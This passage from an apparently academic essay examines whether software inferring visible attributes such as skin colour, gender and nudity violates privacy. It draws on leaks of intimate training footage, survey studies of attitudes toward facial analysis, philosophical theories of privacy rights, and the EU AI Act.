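Classifier errors are a separate problem that the public debate has largely overlooked. The tests described earlier found that nudity classifiers both flag harmless pictures and miss nude ones, so the promise of "impossible" cannot be met with any current detector. A teenager might be unable to photograph a rash for a doctor, while a determined one might find a pose or filter that the classifier misses. Age checks do not solve this, because the software still has to classify the picture correctly after identifying the user as a child. The government would learn more about the plan's drawbacks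 from independent tests on ordinary family photographs, medical pictures and swimwear than from further promises by the companies.

### When people see the footage

On-device detection keeps users' pictures away from the company's staff, but engineers still need people to label examples, and cameras in homes record things nobody meant to share.

In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the insides of homes so that the machines could learn to recognise furniture and other obstacles. One picture showed a woman sitting on the toilet. Eileen Guo (2022) traced what happened to it in MIT Technology Review's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet. How did screenshots end up on Facebook?* iRobot had sent pictures to Scale AI, a company that pays people to label data, and workers in Venezuela had posted some of them in private online groups. Guo obtained 15 of the screenshots.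 iRobot said they came from special development models that were not sold in shops and whose users had agreed to send it data.

The labellers were asked to mark objects in the room, not to look for nudity. People who agree to let a company collect training data do not necessarily expect a stranger to see them in the bathroom, still less to share the picture with colleagues. The fifteen screenshots prove that the leak happened, but they do not show how many of the more than two million images that iRobot had shared with Scale AI were intimate.

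The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of recordings from cameras in women's bedrooms and bathrooms over several months in 2017, with no work reason to do so. The commission also alleged that Ring had given employees and contractors far wider access to customers' videos than they needed, and had used some of the videos to train algorithms without proper consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete certain videos and the algorithms derived from them.

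Camera glasses also affect the privacy of people who never bought them. In early 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi, Kenya, who labelled recordings from Meta's glasses had seen people undressing and using the toilet. The wearer may have accepted Meta's terms, but a partner filmed walking out of the shower has not agreed to anything. That partner would probably care much more about a worker seeing the footage than about a classifier labelling it "nudity".

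## What people say about being classified

Two surveys with about 8,200 participants in total suggest that many people accept software inferring gender or skin colour to choose advertisements, and that fewer accept it in hiring. Neither survey covered nudity or video. Smaller studies covered those topics by asking people to rate how much they would mind revealing something, or by interviewing them about videos they had posted.

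### How violated people expect to feel

Orekondy and colleagues, who built VISPR, also asked people how much they would mind revealing the attributes in it. The 305 respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Of these, 57% were from the United States and 38% from India, and most were under 40.

Participants imagined that they had accidentally posted a fact about themselves from an anonymous account on a public platform, and that only a slow moderator could delete it. They rated how violated they would feel for each of 67 attributes, using a five-point scale that included what they would do about the post. A 1 meant that they wouldn't care, a 3 that they would message the moderator and give up if nobody replied, and a 5 that they would not give up until the post was gone.

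Most people ranked the attributes in a similar order. A minority were especially sensitive about matters such as religion, political views or sexual orientation, and some rated all the attributes roughly equally. The paper shows the results for individual attributes only in charts, without exact scores for skin colour, gender or nudity.

In a second study, about 50 people rated each half of the attributes. They first looked at groups of photographs, imagined that the pictures showed them or a family member, and rated how comfortable they would be sharing the photographs publicly. They then answered the earlier question about accidentally revealing each attribute. The two ratings agreed well for passports and credit cards, but people were more comfortable sharing ordinary photographs, such as family pictures or cars with visible number plates, than their answers about the attributes implied.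 The ratings differed by an average of 1.1 points on the five-point scale.

Orekondy and colleagues conclude that people often misjudge the risk in photographs, but part of this apparent misjudgement may come from differences between the questions people were asked. Someone could reasonably be comfortable choosing to share a family photograph, yet upset if they leaked a fact by accident and couldn't delete it.

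### Advertising and hiring

In *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues asked whether software should draw certain conclusions from a portrait at all. They also recruited on Mechanical Turk, partly because its workers have labelled many of the datasets used to train such software. They had 3,745 participants after removing about a thousand others, mostly for rushing or failing attention checks.

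About half of the participants read about an advertising company that analyses portraits of social media users to show them more suitable products. The others read about an employer that analyses application photographs, alongside other assessments, to decide who is suitable for a job. Participants then rated eight inferences from 1 (strongly agree that the inference is acceptable) to 7 (strongly disagree). The average ratings come from the *Appendix* by Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues (2022).

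| Inference | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | 2.03 | 3.16 |
| Gender | 2.66 | 3.82 |
| Skin colour | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| Emotional expression | 2.97 | 3.62 |
| Assertiveness | 4.69 | 4.89 |
| Likability | 5.04 | 5.16 |
| Intelligence | 5.25 | 5.34 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.29 | 5.18 |

People rejected inferences about character in both advertising and hiring, but their views on inferring gender and skin colour depended on the purpose. The paper says that a majority considered these two inferences permissible in advertising but impermissible in hiring. The average ratings hardly support the claim about hiring, because both are close to the neutral rating of 4, and the one for gender leans slightly towards agreement.

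Many people must have chosen ratings for skin colour near one end of the scale or the other, so an average near 4 does not mean that people were indifferent. Across both settings, the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.25, more than the 2.0 that an even spread over the seven options would give.

Some participants rated whether an inference was "fair", others whether it was "reasonable", "responsible" or one of three similar words, but the choice of word had no meaningful effect on their ratings. Expertise didn't seem to matter much either. Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2022), in *AI Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*, found that competence in AI didn't affect people's ratings, although it did affect some of their reasons.

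### Reasons for accepting or rejecting an inference

Participants also explained each rating in writing. Engelmann and colleagues sorted a sample of the explanations by hand, then trained a language model to sort the rest. The table shows how often people gave each main reason, as a share of those who accepted or rejected the inference in that setting.

| Reason | Skin colour, advertising | Skin colour, hiring | Gender, advertising | Gender, hiring |
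|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept: AI can tell | 62% | 73% | 52% | 57% |
| Accept: relevant to the decision | 21% | 7% | 29% | 20% |
| Reject: irrelevant to the decision | 27% | 48% | 12% | 44% |
| Reject: causes harm | 41% | 36% | 28% | 24% |
| Reject: AI cannot tell | 11% | 5% | 33% | 17% |
| Reject: AI has human biases | 12% | 5% | 16% | 6% |

Most people who accepted the inferences argued that a photograph shows gender or skin colour, so software can detect it too. Others thought the information was useful. One participant wrote that "People with different skin colors need different products", and another supposed that men would rather not see advertisements for bras. In hiring, participants usually objected that these attributes should not matter, or that using them would be discriminatory. A few would accept an employer inferring skin colour to make its workforce more diverse.

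People who rejected the inferences doubted the software's accuracy more often for gender than for skin colour. In the tests described earlier, however, software matched annotators' labels more reliably for gender than for exact skin tone. These findings are compatible if the doubters meant that nobody can see a person's gender, however well software predicts annotators' labels. Even some people who accepted gender inference noted that it would exclude anyone who is neither male nor female.

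The survey had no category for privacy. Someone who thought an advertiser had no right to know their skin colour might have been counted under "irrelevant" or "causes harm". The survey is therefore good evidence that people care about what a company does with a label, but it does not show how many consider the inference itself a violation of privacy.

### Differences between countries

*Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar survey of 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States, run to find out whether these views are particular to Americans. The survey used the same two settings but replaced assertiveness and likability with age and beauty.

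Across the four countries, the average rating for skin colour was 3.3 in advertising and 4.1 in hiring, close to the results of the first survey. Participants disagreed about skin colour more than about any other inference, within and between countries. Many thought it was easy to see but irrelevant to the decision, or worried about discrimination. Their reasons varied more for gender. Some thought a portrait was enough to infer it, while one objected that "appearance does not imply a person's gender".

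The researchers classified more than 35,000 explanations. The share of reasons favourable to the software was 53% in Kenya, 42% in the United States, 38% in Argentina and 31% in Japan. In all four countries, people called an inference irrelevant more often in the hiring scenario than in the advertising one.

The differences between countries are less certain than they appear from these figures. The samples matched each country's population fairly well by age and gender, but about two thirds of the Kenyan participants had a university degree, compared with the researchers' target of half. The software that sorted the explanations also made a fair number of mistakes (its F1 score was 0.71).

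In this survey, Ullstein and colleagues put privacy in the same category as discrimination, other harms and general distrust of AI, and the whole category made up only about 5% of all the reasons given. This suggests that privacy was not the first objection most people thought of. It is weaker evidence that they would not mind losing privacy, because the researchers asked whether each inference was justifiable in a scenario where the company already had the portrait.

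### People who post videos

Interviews give a better idea of what people fear. In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, including 11 students, about what vision-language models could infer from videos on social media. The interviews averaged about half an hour.

Thirteen of the 17 said that models can infer basic facts such as age and gender, and they did not find this surprising. One said that if a person appears in the video, gender "should be very easy to tell". That may be too confident when it comes to the gender of the video's creator, which the human judges in *The Pervasive Blind Spot* got right only 67% of the time.

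Inferences about location alarmed people more. One participant was shocked when a model identified the street in a photograph of a pigeon, and said it "felt like a complete privacy leak". Eight of the 17 participants feared that someone could use a model to identify them and then harass them or publish their personal details. Seven worried about misuse such as scams or the sale of their data, and six about surveillance and profiling.

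Gender mattered partly in combination with location. One participant feared that men who worked out that they lived in the same city might send harassing messages. Viewers can usually see the gender of someone in a video without software, but if a model also infers the city, they may be able to find that person. A survey with questions about only one attribute at a time would not reveal this danger.

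Wrong inferences also worried people. One participant feared that a video showing the Batu Caves, a religious landmark, might lead a model to wrongly label them a local Indian interested in Buddhism. The same person pointed out that an error can be useful, because a model that misidentifies a landmark does not reveal where the video was made.

Participants' willingness to share information depended on how it would be used. One was happy for an app to know their height and weight if this helped them choose clothes. Another would accept being classed as a student or a keen runner in return for useful recommendations, but objected to companies using their phone number for marketing.

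Ten participants avoided recording or posting some things, and seven edited their videos, for example by blurring road signs. They had mixed views on how well this worked. One thought blurring was effective about 80% of the time, while another said of such precautions, "psychologically it feels effective". Blurring a sign can hide an address, but blurring a face does much less to hide gender, as the anonymization experiments showed.

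These interviews cannot show how common such fears are. Zhang and colleagues asked specifically about risks and harms, which may partly explain why participants said little about benefits. Some fears rested on guesses about how the software works. For example, one participant suspected that a model had read information from their photo album.

### Transgender people's views of gender recognition

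The large surveys include too few people outside the categories "male" and "female" to measure their views reliably. Only 14 of the 4,468 participants in the four-country survey identified as non-binary, and about 15 people in the earlier American survey chose "other".

Foad Hamidi, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Stacy Branham interviewed 13 transgender people for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018). The interviewees' attitudes to automatic gender recognition were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could recognise something as subjective as gender, and worried about their privacy and the consequences of being misgendered.

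Thirteen interviews are too few to estimate how many transgender people share these views, but they are a good reason not to treat the survey's average rating of 2.66 for gender in advertising as public consent. Most of the survey's participants could expect the software to get their gender right, so they faced less risk of harm.

### From attitudes to harm

Stated attitudes are fairly direct evidence of distress, which is one kind of harm, but people may be poor at predicting how they would feel. Someone who rates an inference as acceptable in a two-minute exercise might be upset to see the label "female, 45–54, overweight" next to their own picture. Others might expect to feel violated and then not mind. Some of the people interviewed for *Through Their Eyes* described real experiences, but the surveys covered only hypothetical ones.

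Attitudes are a poor guide to other harms, because people often do not know that software has classified them. Visitors to the Canadian shopping centres described earlier could hardly object to an age estimate they did not know about. If an employer rejects an applicant because of a gender label, the applicant may never learn why. A survey of applicants would probably miss this harm, and finding it requires records of the employer's decisions.

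People who do nothing to protect their privacy may still care about it. One participant in *Through Their Eyes* knew how to remove sensitive details from videos but took no precautions, and another said that "the cost of hiding information is very high". Blurring every revealing detail in a video of several minutes is tedious, and a commuter can hardly avoid the cameras in a metro station, so doing nothing is weak evidence of consent. A high rating on a survey is also weak evidence of strong feelings, since giving one takes no effort.

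The surveys also don't test whether people's objections depend on who makes an inference or whether it is recorded, the comparison that matters most for visible attributes. Engelmann and colleagues varied what the company did with an inference, but neither of these factors. A more useful experiment would ask some people about a shop assistant who notices a customer's gender, others about a camera that counts the customer by gender and deletes the picture, and others about a camera that stores the gender label with the customer's face. If people objected only to the second camera, the record would be the problem. If they objected to both cameras but not to the assistant, they would presumably mind the automated inference itself.

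## Can inferring a visible fact violate privacy?

Surveys show what people mind, but not whether inferring a fact about them wrongs them. Philosophers have debated that question mostly using examples of hidden facts, such as an illness or a vote. Some of their arguments lead to different conclusions for skin colour, gender and nudity, which are usually visible.

Suppose the pedestrian at the street crossing is a woman with bare brown arms. A passer-by notices this and soon forgets it, while software connected to the camera on the lamp post records "female" and a skin tone in a database. If the software's operator wrongs her and the passer-by does not, the fact alone cannot be the reason, because it is the same in both cases.

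People can lose privacy without anyone violating their rights, for example when they let a friend read their diary. Mainz's doctoral thesis, *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer* (2021), treats having privacy and having a right to it as separate questions. The dispute about inference is mainly about whether it violates that right.

### If the footage is legitimate

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the "Inference Principle", which says that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anybody's right to privacy. In one example, Jones often talks about his pickup truck to his neighbour Tim, a data scientist. Tim trains a model on public data and finds that owners of this type of truck mostly vote Republican. He then calculates by computer that Jones very probably does too. Jones wanted to keep his politics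 private, but Mainz holds that Tim has not violated his right to privacy.

The argument's first premise is that Tim obtained all the information legitimately, since Jones told him about the truck and the training data were public. The second is that drawing a conclusion from such information is an unobjectionable step. Mainz argues that if someone starts from an unobjectionable situation and takes only unobjectionable steps, the result is also unobjectionable. This resembles Robert Nozick's theory that a distribution of property is just if it arose from a just one through just steps.

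The principle clearly protects the passer-by from the charge of violating privacy, but it protects the camera's operator only if filming the pedestrian was legitimate. Mainz deliberately leaves open what makes obtaining information legitimate. So someone who thinks a city may not film everyone who crosses a road can accept the whole principle and still object to the label.

The same applies to the pictures used to train the classifier. Tim's inference is legitimate partly because he obtained his training data legitimately. If developers collected their pictures without consent, and doing so was wrong, the principle does not settle whether the classifier's inferences are legitimate.

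The premise that inferring is unobjectionable is harder to defend for software than for people. Mainz supports it by pointing out that, on the standard view, nobody violates a right merely by thinking or knowing something. But writing "female" into a database is an action, not a thought. Mainz argues that even if thoughts can violate rights, Tim does nothing wrong, because his computer made the inference. This answers the objection that thoughts can violate rights, but it also means that the standard view about thoughts can't be used to defend the computer's inference.

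Observations that are harmless on their own can also violate privacy when combined. A neighbour who sees someone leave for work does nothing wrong, but one who writes down every departure for a month and works out when the house will be empty seems to have gone too far. A defender of the principle could reply that the wrong lies in keeping the list or in the plan behind it. For the street camera, this would mean objecting to the database of labels rather than to the labelling itself.

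The hardest case for the principle involves nudity. Mainz mentions a rival thesis by the philosopher Lauritz Munch, who sees no good reason to treat looking with an X-ray device differently from inferring the same information statistically. Suppose a program uses the street clip to produce an accurate picture of the pedestrian without her clothes. An X-ray camera that produced the same picture would clearly violate her right to privacy. The program used only visible pixels and its training, so the Inference Principle seems to permit it, but she has little reason to care which method the operator chose. Few people in her position would be convinced by a defender of the principle who called the picture degrading but not a breach of privacy.

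### Samaritans Radar and the role of intention

In 2014 the charity Samaritans, which runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. Samaritans did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned or ask for their consent. It said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Critics started a petition against the app within days, and Samaritans took it offline permanently nine days after launch.

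Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, trace Samaritans' answer to an older view, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson set out in 1975. According to Thomson, people who let others see something waive their right to keep it private, even if they do so by accident. A page from Pomona College gives the example of a watch, whose owner has a right that others not look at it but tacitly permits them to by wearing it in public. Thomson did not discuss inferences, but Rumbold and Wilson think the same logic would cover anything others can infer from what they are allowed to look at.

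On this view, the pedestrian has given everyone permission to see her arms, and software may record their colour. However, according to the Pomona College page, Thomson also recognised rights that govern how others use information. Permission to look at someone may therefore not cover every use of what one sees.

Rumbold and Wilson reject the idea that people can waive a right by accident. Someone who leaves the keys in their car has not given the car away. Similarly, a fact that someone has kept private stays protected unless they meant to reveal it, even if others can infer it from what that person published on purpose. In their main example, an actress posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not knowing that it reveals a rare disorder. A researcher who works this out and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy.

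Rumbold and Wilson's theory has limits that matter for visible attributes. It exempts information that was never private, and the duty applies only when there is reason to think the person would want to keep the information private. For instance, the researcher could publish Annabel's eye colour even if he had inferred it from her DNA.

The pedestrian never kept the colour of her bare arms private, so even on this theory, correctly labelling her skin tone does not violate her right to privacy. Rumbold and Wilson therefore agree with Mainz about the simplest case, though for different reasons.

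Rumbold and Wilson's theory and the Inference Principle lead to different conclusions when software infers more than a bystander would notice. Suppose the pedestrian is a transgender woman and the people around her don't know it. As noted earlier, gait classifiers probably rely on signs of biological sex, so one might label her "male". That label would misstate her gender, but it could also reveal her sex at birth, which she has chosen to keep private. If the operator has reason to expect this, the inference is an infringement under Rumbold and Wilson's theory. Under the Inference Principle, inferring her sex at birth from legitimate footage does not violate her privacy.

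Accidental nudity is another exception to the rule that anyone may use visible facts. If the wind lifts the pedestrian's dress, she did not mean to show anything. Rumbold and Wilson would excuse the people facing her because they cannot help seeing, but those people would still have a duty not to tell others. An operator whose software labels the moment "partial nudity" and stores it does not have that excuse.

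Mainz objects that the theory demands far too much. If Tim knows he won't be able to stop himself inferring Jones's politics, the theory would require him to look away before he sees the truck, or put his fingers in his ears when Jones talks about it. Rumbold and Wilson themselves admit the strange result that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and tried to deduce her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right to privacy even if he told nobody.

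This is a serious problem for a theory about human thought but a much smaller one for a rule about software, because an operator can easily decide not to install a gender classifier, while a passer-by can hardly help noticing that someone is a woman.

Mainz also argues that people can waive rights unintentionally, because consent may depend on what they communicate rather than what they intend. This is more plausible for someone who posts on a website known for profiling its users than for the pedestrian, because crossing a road communicates little that could be taken as consent.

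In practice, operators also do not know what each person wants to keep private. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of a photograph of a married woman in her garden with her hair down. Sharing it could be a serious violation among Orthodox Jews but trivial elsewhere. They say that people should consider whether someone might belong to a minority with different norms. The operator of a camera on a busy street can be almost certain that some of the people it films belong to such a minority, but cannot tell which ones. A nudity detector trained on the datasets described earlier would not detect uncovered hair.

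### The norms of the setting

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) starts from the setting instead of the person's intentions. Each setting has norms about what information people share and who may pass it on to whom, and breaking them violates privacy even if the information comes from a public place. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition, but not about their salary. According to Rumbold and Wilson, Nissenbaum's later analysis of an information flow considers the type of information, the roles of the people involved and the terms on which it passes between them.

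This theory can explain why the same visible fact is harmless in one case and harmful in another. People in a street expect others to see roughly who they are, and they may also accept a road authority counting pedestrians by gender and deleting the footage. If the authority sells the label "female" to an advertiser, along with the time and place, the fact is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed. It is worse still if a former partner gets hold of that record. The theory also fits the survey finding that people object more to inferring gender for hiring than for advertising.

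Its main weakness is that new technology often arrives before any norms exist. Few people have settled expectations about what a camera on a lamp post may infer. If cities install such cameras everywhere and people get used to them, a flow of information that once broke the norms could become normal. Defenders can reply that norms must also serve the purpose of the setting and treat people fairly, but then existing norms are no longer enough to settle the argument.

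Agreement among researchers does not remove this problem. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* reports that, in a survey of scientists who discuss the theory, understanding varied but no one dissented. The lack of dissent may partly reflect how easily people can describe a norm that supports the verdict they already favour.

Privacy norms about labels can also miss the raw data from which those labels could be inferred. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, discusses bare GPS coordinates, which fall outside the privacy norms of contextual integrity because they appear to have no meaning. The features that a network computes from video also look meaningless, so a company could give them to a partner and truthfully say that it had not shared anyone's gender. Judging a flow by what the recipient could infer would bring these features under the norms, but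 almost any video of a person would then count as a flow of information about gender.

### The record and the loss of obscurity

Someone who accepts that the label is harmless may still object to storing it. Much of what people do in public stays practically unknown because finding it takes too much effort. Privacy scholars call this protection obscurity.

Suppose 1,000 cameras film a city for a day. They produce 24,000 hours of footage, which would take one person more than ten years of full-time work to watch. Software could label the footage as it arrives and record, say, a million appearances of pedestrians. If half are labelled "female", searching for that label leaves 500,000. If one in ten of those has a backpack, and one in 20 of those with backpacks wears dark, knee-length clothing, 2,500 are left. Limiting the search to one neighbourhood and one hour might reduce them to a handful.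 Together, the labels make it possible to find one woman, even though each describes something that anyone could see.

Rumbold and Wilson describe a program called Creepy that did something similar with location. It collected the locations attached to someone's public posts and photographs and mapped them. A single location revealed little, but clusters showed where the person lived, worked and spent time.

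*Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, an article on the California Law Review's website, also argues that the danger comes from profiles that make a person "legible to strangers with minimal effort", and that storing personal information does not itself cause harm. On this account, a label becomes harmful mainly when the operator stores it with a time, a place and a link to the same person's other appearances, rather than adding one to a count and deleting the label.

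Deleting the labels but keeping the footage protects people less than it used to. Finding someone in an unlabelled archive once required people to watch it, but the experiment with Reddit photographs suggested that whoever holds the archive can now add labels easily. As inference gets easier, there is therefore less reason to object to labelling in particular and more reason to object to keeping the footage.

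This dispute depends partly on facts that outsiders could check, such as how long the operator keeps the footage, who can search it and whether the system links people across cameras.

### Wrong labels

The Inference Principle doesn't cover mistaken inferences. Mainz assumes the inferences are correct, and adds that it would be strange if false beliefs about people violated their right to privacy.

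That assumption is reasonable for a thought experiment but not for a system in daily use. Mainz also supports the principle with the idea that information includes whatever logically follows from it, but a gender label does not logically follow from a video. If a well-calibrated classifier labels 1,000 people "female", each with a probability of 93%, about 70 of those labels will be wrong, and the operator can know this in advance.

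A wrong label can do harm without violating privacy. If the software labels the pedestrian "male", the operator learns nothing true about her gender, but she may find the label insulting, and a shop or police force may treat her wrongly because of it. This argument from misclassification holds even if every argument about privacy fails. Its strength depends on who is misclassified, and as noted earlier, transgender and non-binary people are misclassified more often than others.

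More accurate gender detection would solve only part of the problem. It cannot help non-binary people if the system offers only two labels, and it might reveal that a transgender person is transgender. More varied training data might reduce errors, but only making fewer inferences, or restricting who sees them, would address the privacy complaint.

### If only the later use matters

Another possibility is that people can do wrong by how they use a label or record, but not by making or keeping it. The legal scholar Daniel Solove takes a related view in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). Solove argues that the law should focus on use, harm and risk instead of giving extra protection to certain kinds of data, because ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts too.

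The street camera supports part of this argument. The label "female" can help a city find out whether women avoid a badly lit crossing at night, but it can also help a stalker narrow a search. A rule that treated both cases alike because both involve gender would miss the main difference, which is how the label is used.

Mainz reaches a similar position by a different argument. He accepts that Facebook might do wrong by using inferred political views to manipulate voters, even if the inference itself is innocent. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, mention a possible exception to people's freedom to reason from the information they have. Rules against discrimination may forbid someone to base certain decisions on sex, race or gender. An employer who can see an applicant's skin colour still may not reject them because of it, though the wrong would be discrimination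 rather than a breach of privacy.

However, responding only to harm that has already happened would often be too late. The pedestrian may never find out why an advertiser ignored her or how a stalker found her. By the time anyone discovers the misuse, the operator may have sold the records or lost them to a hacker. Solove also includes risk, which partly addresses this problem because an operator can create a serious risk long before anyone suffers harm. But a rule based on risk also has to cover how operators collect and store labels, not just how the labels are later used.

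### When nobody looks

Nudity detection is a good test of whether a machine can violate privacy when no person looks at the result. In one case, a phone finds nudity in a photograph, blurs it and warns only the owner. In another, a home camera sends a clip to a company's server, where software labels it "nudity" and no one opens the clip.

According to the epistemic account of privacy, people lose privacy only when someone learns a fact about them. If software does not count as someone, neither the phone nor the server reduces anyone's privacy. The philosopher Kevin Macnish used similar reasoning to conclude that mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency mostly did not violate people's privacy rights, because the agency collected far more information than its staff looked at.

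Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, accepts that people keep their privacy if nobody looks, but does not accept that this settles whether their rights were violated. Suppose someone secretly puts a camera in another person's house and never watches the footage. Nobody has learned anything, but the person who hid the camera still seems to have violated the other's right to privacy. This leaves the problem of explaining how someone can violate that right without diminishing the other person's privacy.

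Philosophers have proposed at least three explanations. Björn Lundgren argues that people have a right not to have others put their privacy at substantial risk. Carissa Véliz argues that the right covers robust privacy, so someone violates it by securing a position from which they can easily look, if they intend to look now or in some other circumstances. Munch suggests that every violation involves a step that could form part of an inquiry, such as gathering evidence. The table applies these proposals to the two examples.

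| What a violation requires | Phone that warns only its owner | Unopened clip on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Someone learns a fact (Macnish) | not met | not met |
| Substantial risk to privacy (Lundgren) | not met if the result stays on the phone | met if many employees can open clips |
| Ability and intention to look (Véliz) | not met by the company | met only if someone intends to look |
| A step that could belong to an inquiry (Munch) | arguably met | met |

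Munch offers only a necessary condition. A step of inquiry can be acceptable, for instance because the phone's owner switched the scanner on. But the person in the photograph may be someone else, and the owner's agreement doesn't settle whether that person has grounds for complaint.

Munch argues against Véliz's proposal that buying an X-ray device to spy on a neighbour is not yet a violation, because the violation begins when the buyer uses the device. Munch's objection to Lundgren's proposal is that someone could read a stranger's diary but reason so badly that they form only false beliefs. The risk that they will learn the truth is almost zero, yet reading the diary still seems to violate the stranger's right. *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* (Lundgren, 2026) rejects the inquiry account and defends the focus on risk. It argues that the puzzle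 has a simple solution, which also applies to rights that protect interests other than privacy.

These disagreements rest largely on intuitions about invented cases. Powell (2025), in *Privacy*, argues that philosophers rely too heavily on such intuitions when defining the right to privacy. Focusing on risk is more practical for real systems because outsiders can partly measure it. If each clip has a one in 10,000 chance per year of being opened by a stranger, a household with 150 intimate clips has about a 1.5% chance per year that a stranger will open at least one. Deleting clips sooner or letting fewer employees open them would reduce that risk. Nobody has shown how large a risk must be to count as "substantial", but a company that does not know who can open its clips cannot claim that the risk is small.

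Labelling a clip can also increase or reduce the risk to privacy. Without labels, an employee who wants to watch people undress would have to search through many recordings. A "nudity" label lets the employee find the intimate ones quickly. The same inference reduces the risk if the software uses it to delete the clip or blur it before uploading. A machine's inference can therefore endanger privacy before any person sees the result, depending on what the system does with it.

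### Inferences from other people's data

A classifier can label the pedestrian only because its developers trained it on labelled pictures of thousands of other people. Philosophers call it a "privacy dependency" when information about one person lets others infer something about someone else.

Munch and Mainz begin with identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test and announces online that he is predisposed to a heart disease. Carl has known about the condition for years and told nobody. Since identical twins have the same genes, Peter has also revealed Carl's secret. Peter thinks he may share facts about himself, while Carl thinks Peter has violated his right to privacy.

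Munch and Mainz accept that Carl may have a case, but argue that others in his position usually will not. People who share information normally can't know what a recipient will be able to infer about others. A man might describe his brother's odd behaviour to a friend who has read a lot of medical research and can infer an illness from the description. Blaming the man would be unfair because he could not reasonably have foreseen the inference. The twins are a special case because it is common knowledge that relatives share genes.

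By this reasoning, someone who posts ordinary videos of themselves does not violate the pedestrian's right to privacy, even if a company later uses the videos to train a gender classifier. Someone who knowingly helps a company build an intrusive system may be doing something wrong, but Munch and Mainz classify this as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. They leave open whether companies that exploit such dependencies violate privacy themselves.

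The article also challenges one defence of the Inference Principle. Mainz had argued that people who waive their right over some information also waive it over whatever others can infer from it. Munch and Mainz reject this because it would hold people responsible for inferences they could not foresee. The principle could still be true if people never had a right against inferences, which Munch and Mainz leave open. But then nobody could defend the camera's label by saying that the pedestrian gave up her right when she went outside.

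Dependencies also limit what individual consent can achieve. *Predictive Privacy and Collective Data Protection* (Mühlhoff, 2022) argues that companies can predict sensitive facts about one person whenever enough others disclose those facts along with data about their behaviour. The pedestrian could refuse every consent form and still be easy to classify. Removing one volunteer from a large training set would also hardly change the classifier. Mühlhoff therefore favours collective protection, and Munch and Mainz suggest that the state might regulate dependencies much as it regulates other activities that harm third parties.

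In response to a related worry, Mainz argues that people constantly infer things about others from what their friends say, and that a company doing this for many people is no different in principle. Scale makes a large difference to obscurity, though it may not affect whether a single inference violates a right. A company that infers many people's politics can produce a searchable list of them, which a person guessing a friend's politics does not.

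### When inference protects people

The best argument for labelling skin colour is that nobody can find some kinds of bias without it. Suppose a car's automatic braking software misses 1% of light-skinned pedestrians and 5% of dark-skinned ones. If 90% of the pedestrians in a test have light skin, the software misses 1.4% overall, which the engineers might consider acceptable. They would discover that it misses dark-skinned people five times as often only if someone had labelled the test footage by skin tone.

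This is a strong argument that assigning people a skin colour is sometimes acceptable. The pedestrian would benefit from such a test. But the argument only justifies labelling a test sample, not labelling everyone who crosses the street and keeping the results.

It also gives only limited support to automatic inference. Suppose software mislabels the skin colour of one in ten people in each group in the test. Because there are so many more light-skinned people, half of those labelled "dark" would have light skin. The measured miss rates would be about 3% for the "dark" group and 1% for the "light" group, so half of the gap would disappear. Labels from the people themselves, or from careful annotators, would measure the gap more accurately. Testers may still need some real street footage, but they can delete the labels once they have calculated the error rates.

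For gender, a classifier is an even poorer substitute for asking people, because it might repeat the mistakes of the software being tested. The fairness argument therefore supports collecting gender labels from people who agree to provide them, but gives little reason to infer gender from strangers' appearance.

Nudity detection is easier to justify, because software often has to detect nudity to hide it. For example, if software on the robot vacuum cleaner that photographed a woman on the toilet had recognised what the picture showed and deleted it, no worker would have seen it. Even if this inference infringed the woman's right to privacy, it might be justified, since Rumbold and Wilson allow other moral considerations to outweigh that right.

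That defence is strongest when the software protects the person in the picture and reports to nobody else. A block that overrides the user's wishes, as in the British plan for children's phones, needs a separate justification based on the dangers to children. The consequences of errors also differ. If the vacuum cleaner deletes a harmless picture of a beige sofa, the company loses one training example, so its engineers could choose a very cautious cut-off and accept many false alarms.

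## Where the law draws the line

Suppose a private company runs the camera on the lamp post and stores each passer-by's skin tone, gender and state of undress, with the time but no name. Whether a European or American rule applies depends mostly on which attribute the software infers and whether the data could identify someone, and much less on what a bystander could have seen.

### What the AI Act bans

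The EU's AI Act regulates biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. This data comes from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as face or gait, and does not have to be precise enough to identify the person. In the Act's preamble, *Recital 16* (AI Act Service Desk) gives sex, age and hair colour as examples of categories. It excludes features that another commercial service cannot work without, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face.

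Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer certain facts about them. These are their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their religion or philosophy, their politics, and whether they belong to a trade union. The list does not include gender or nudity.

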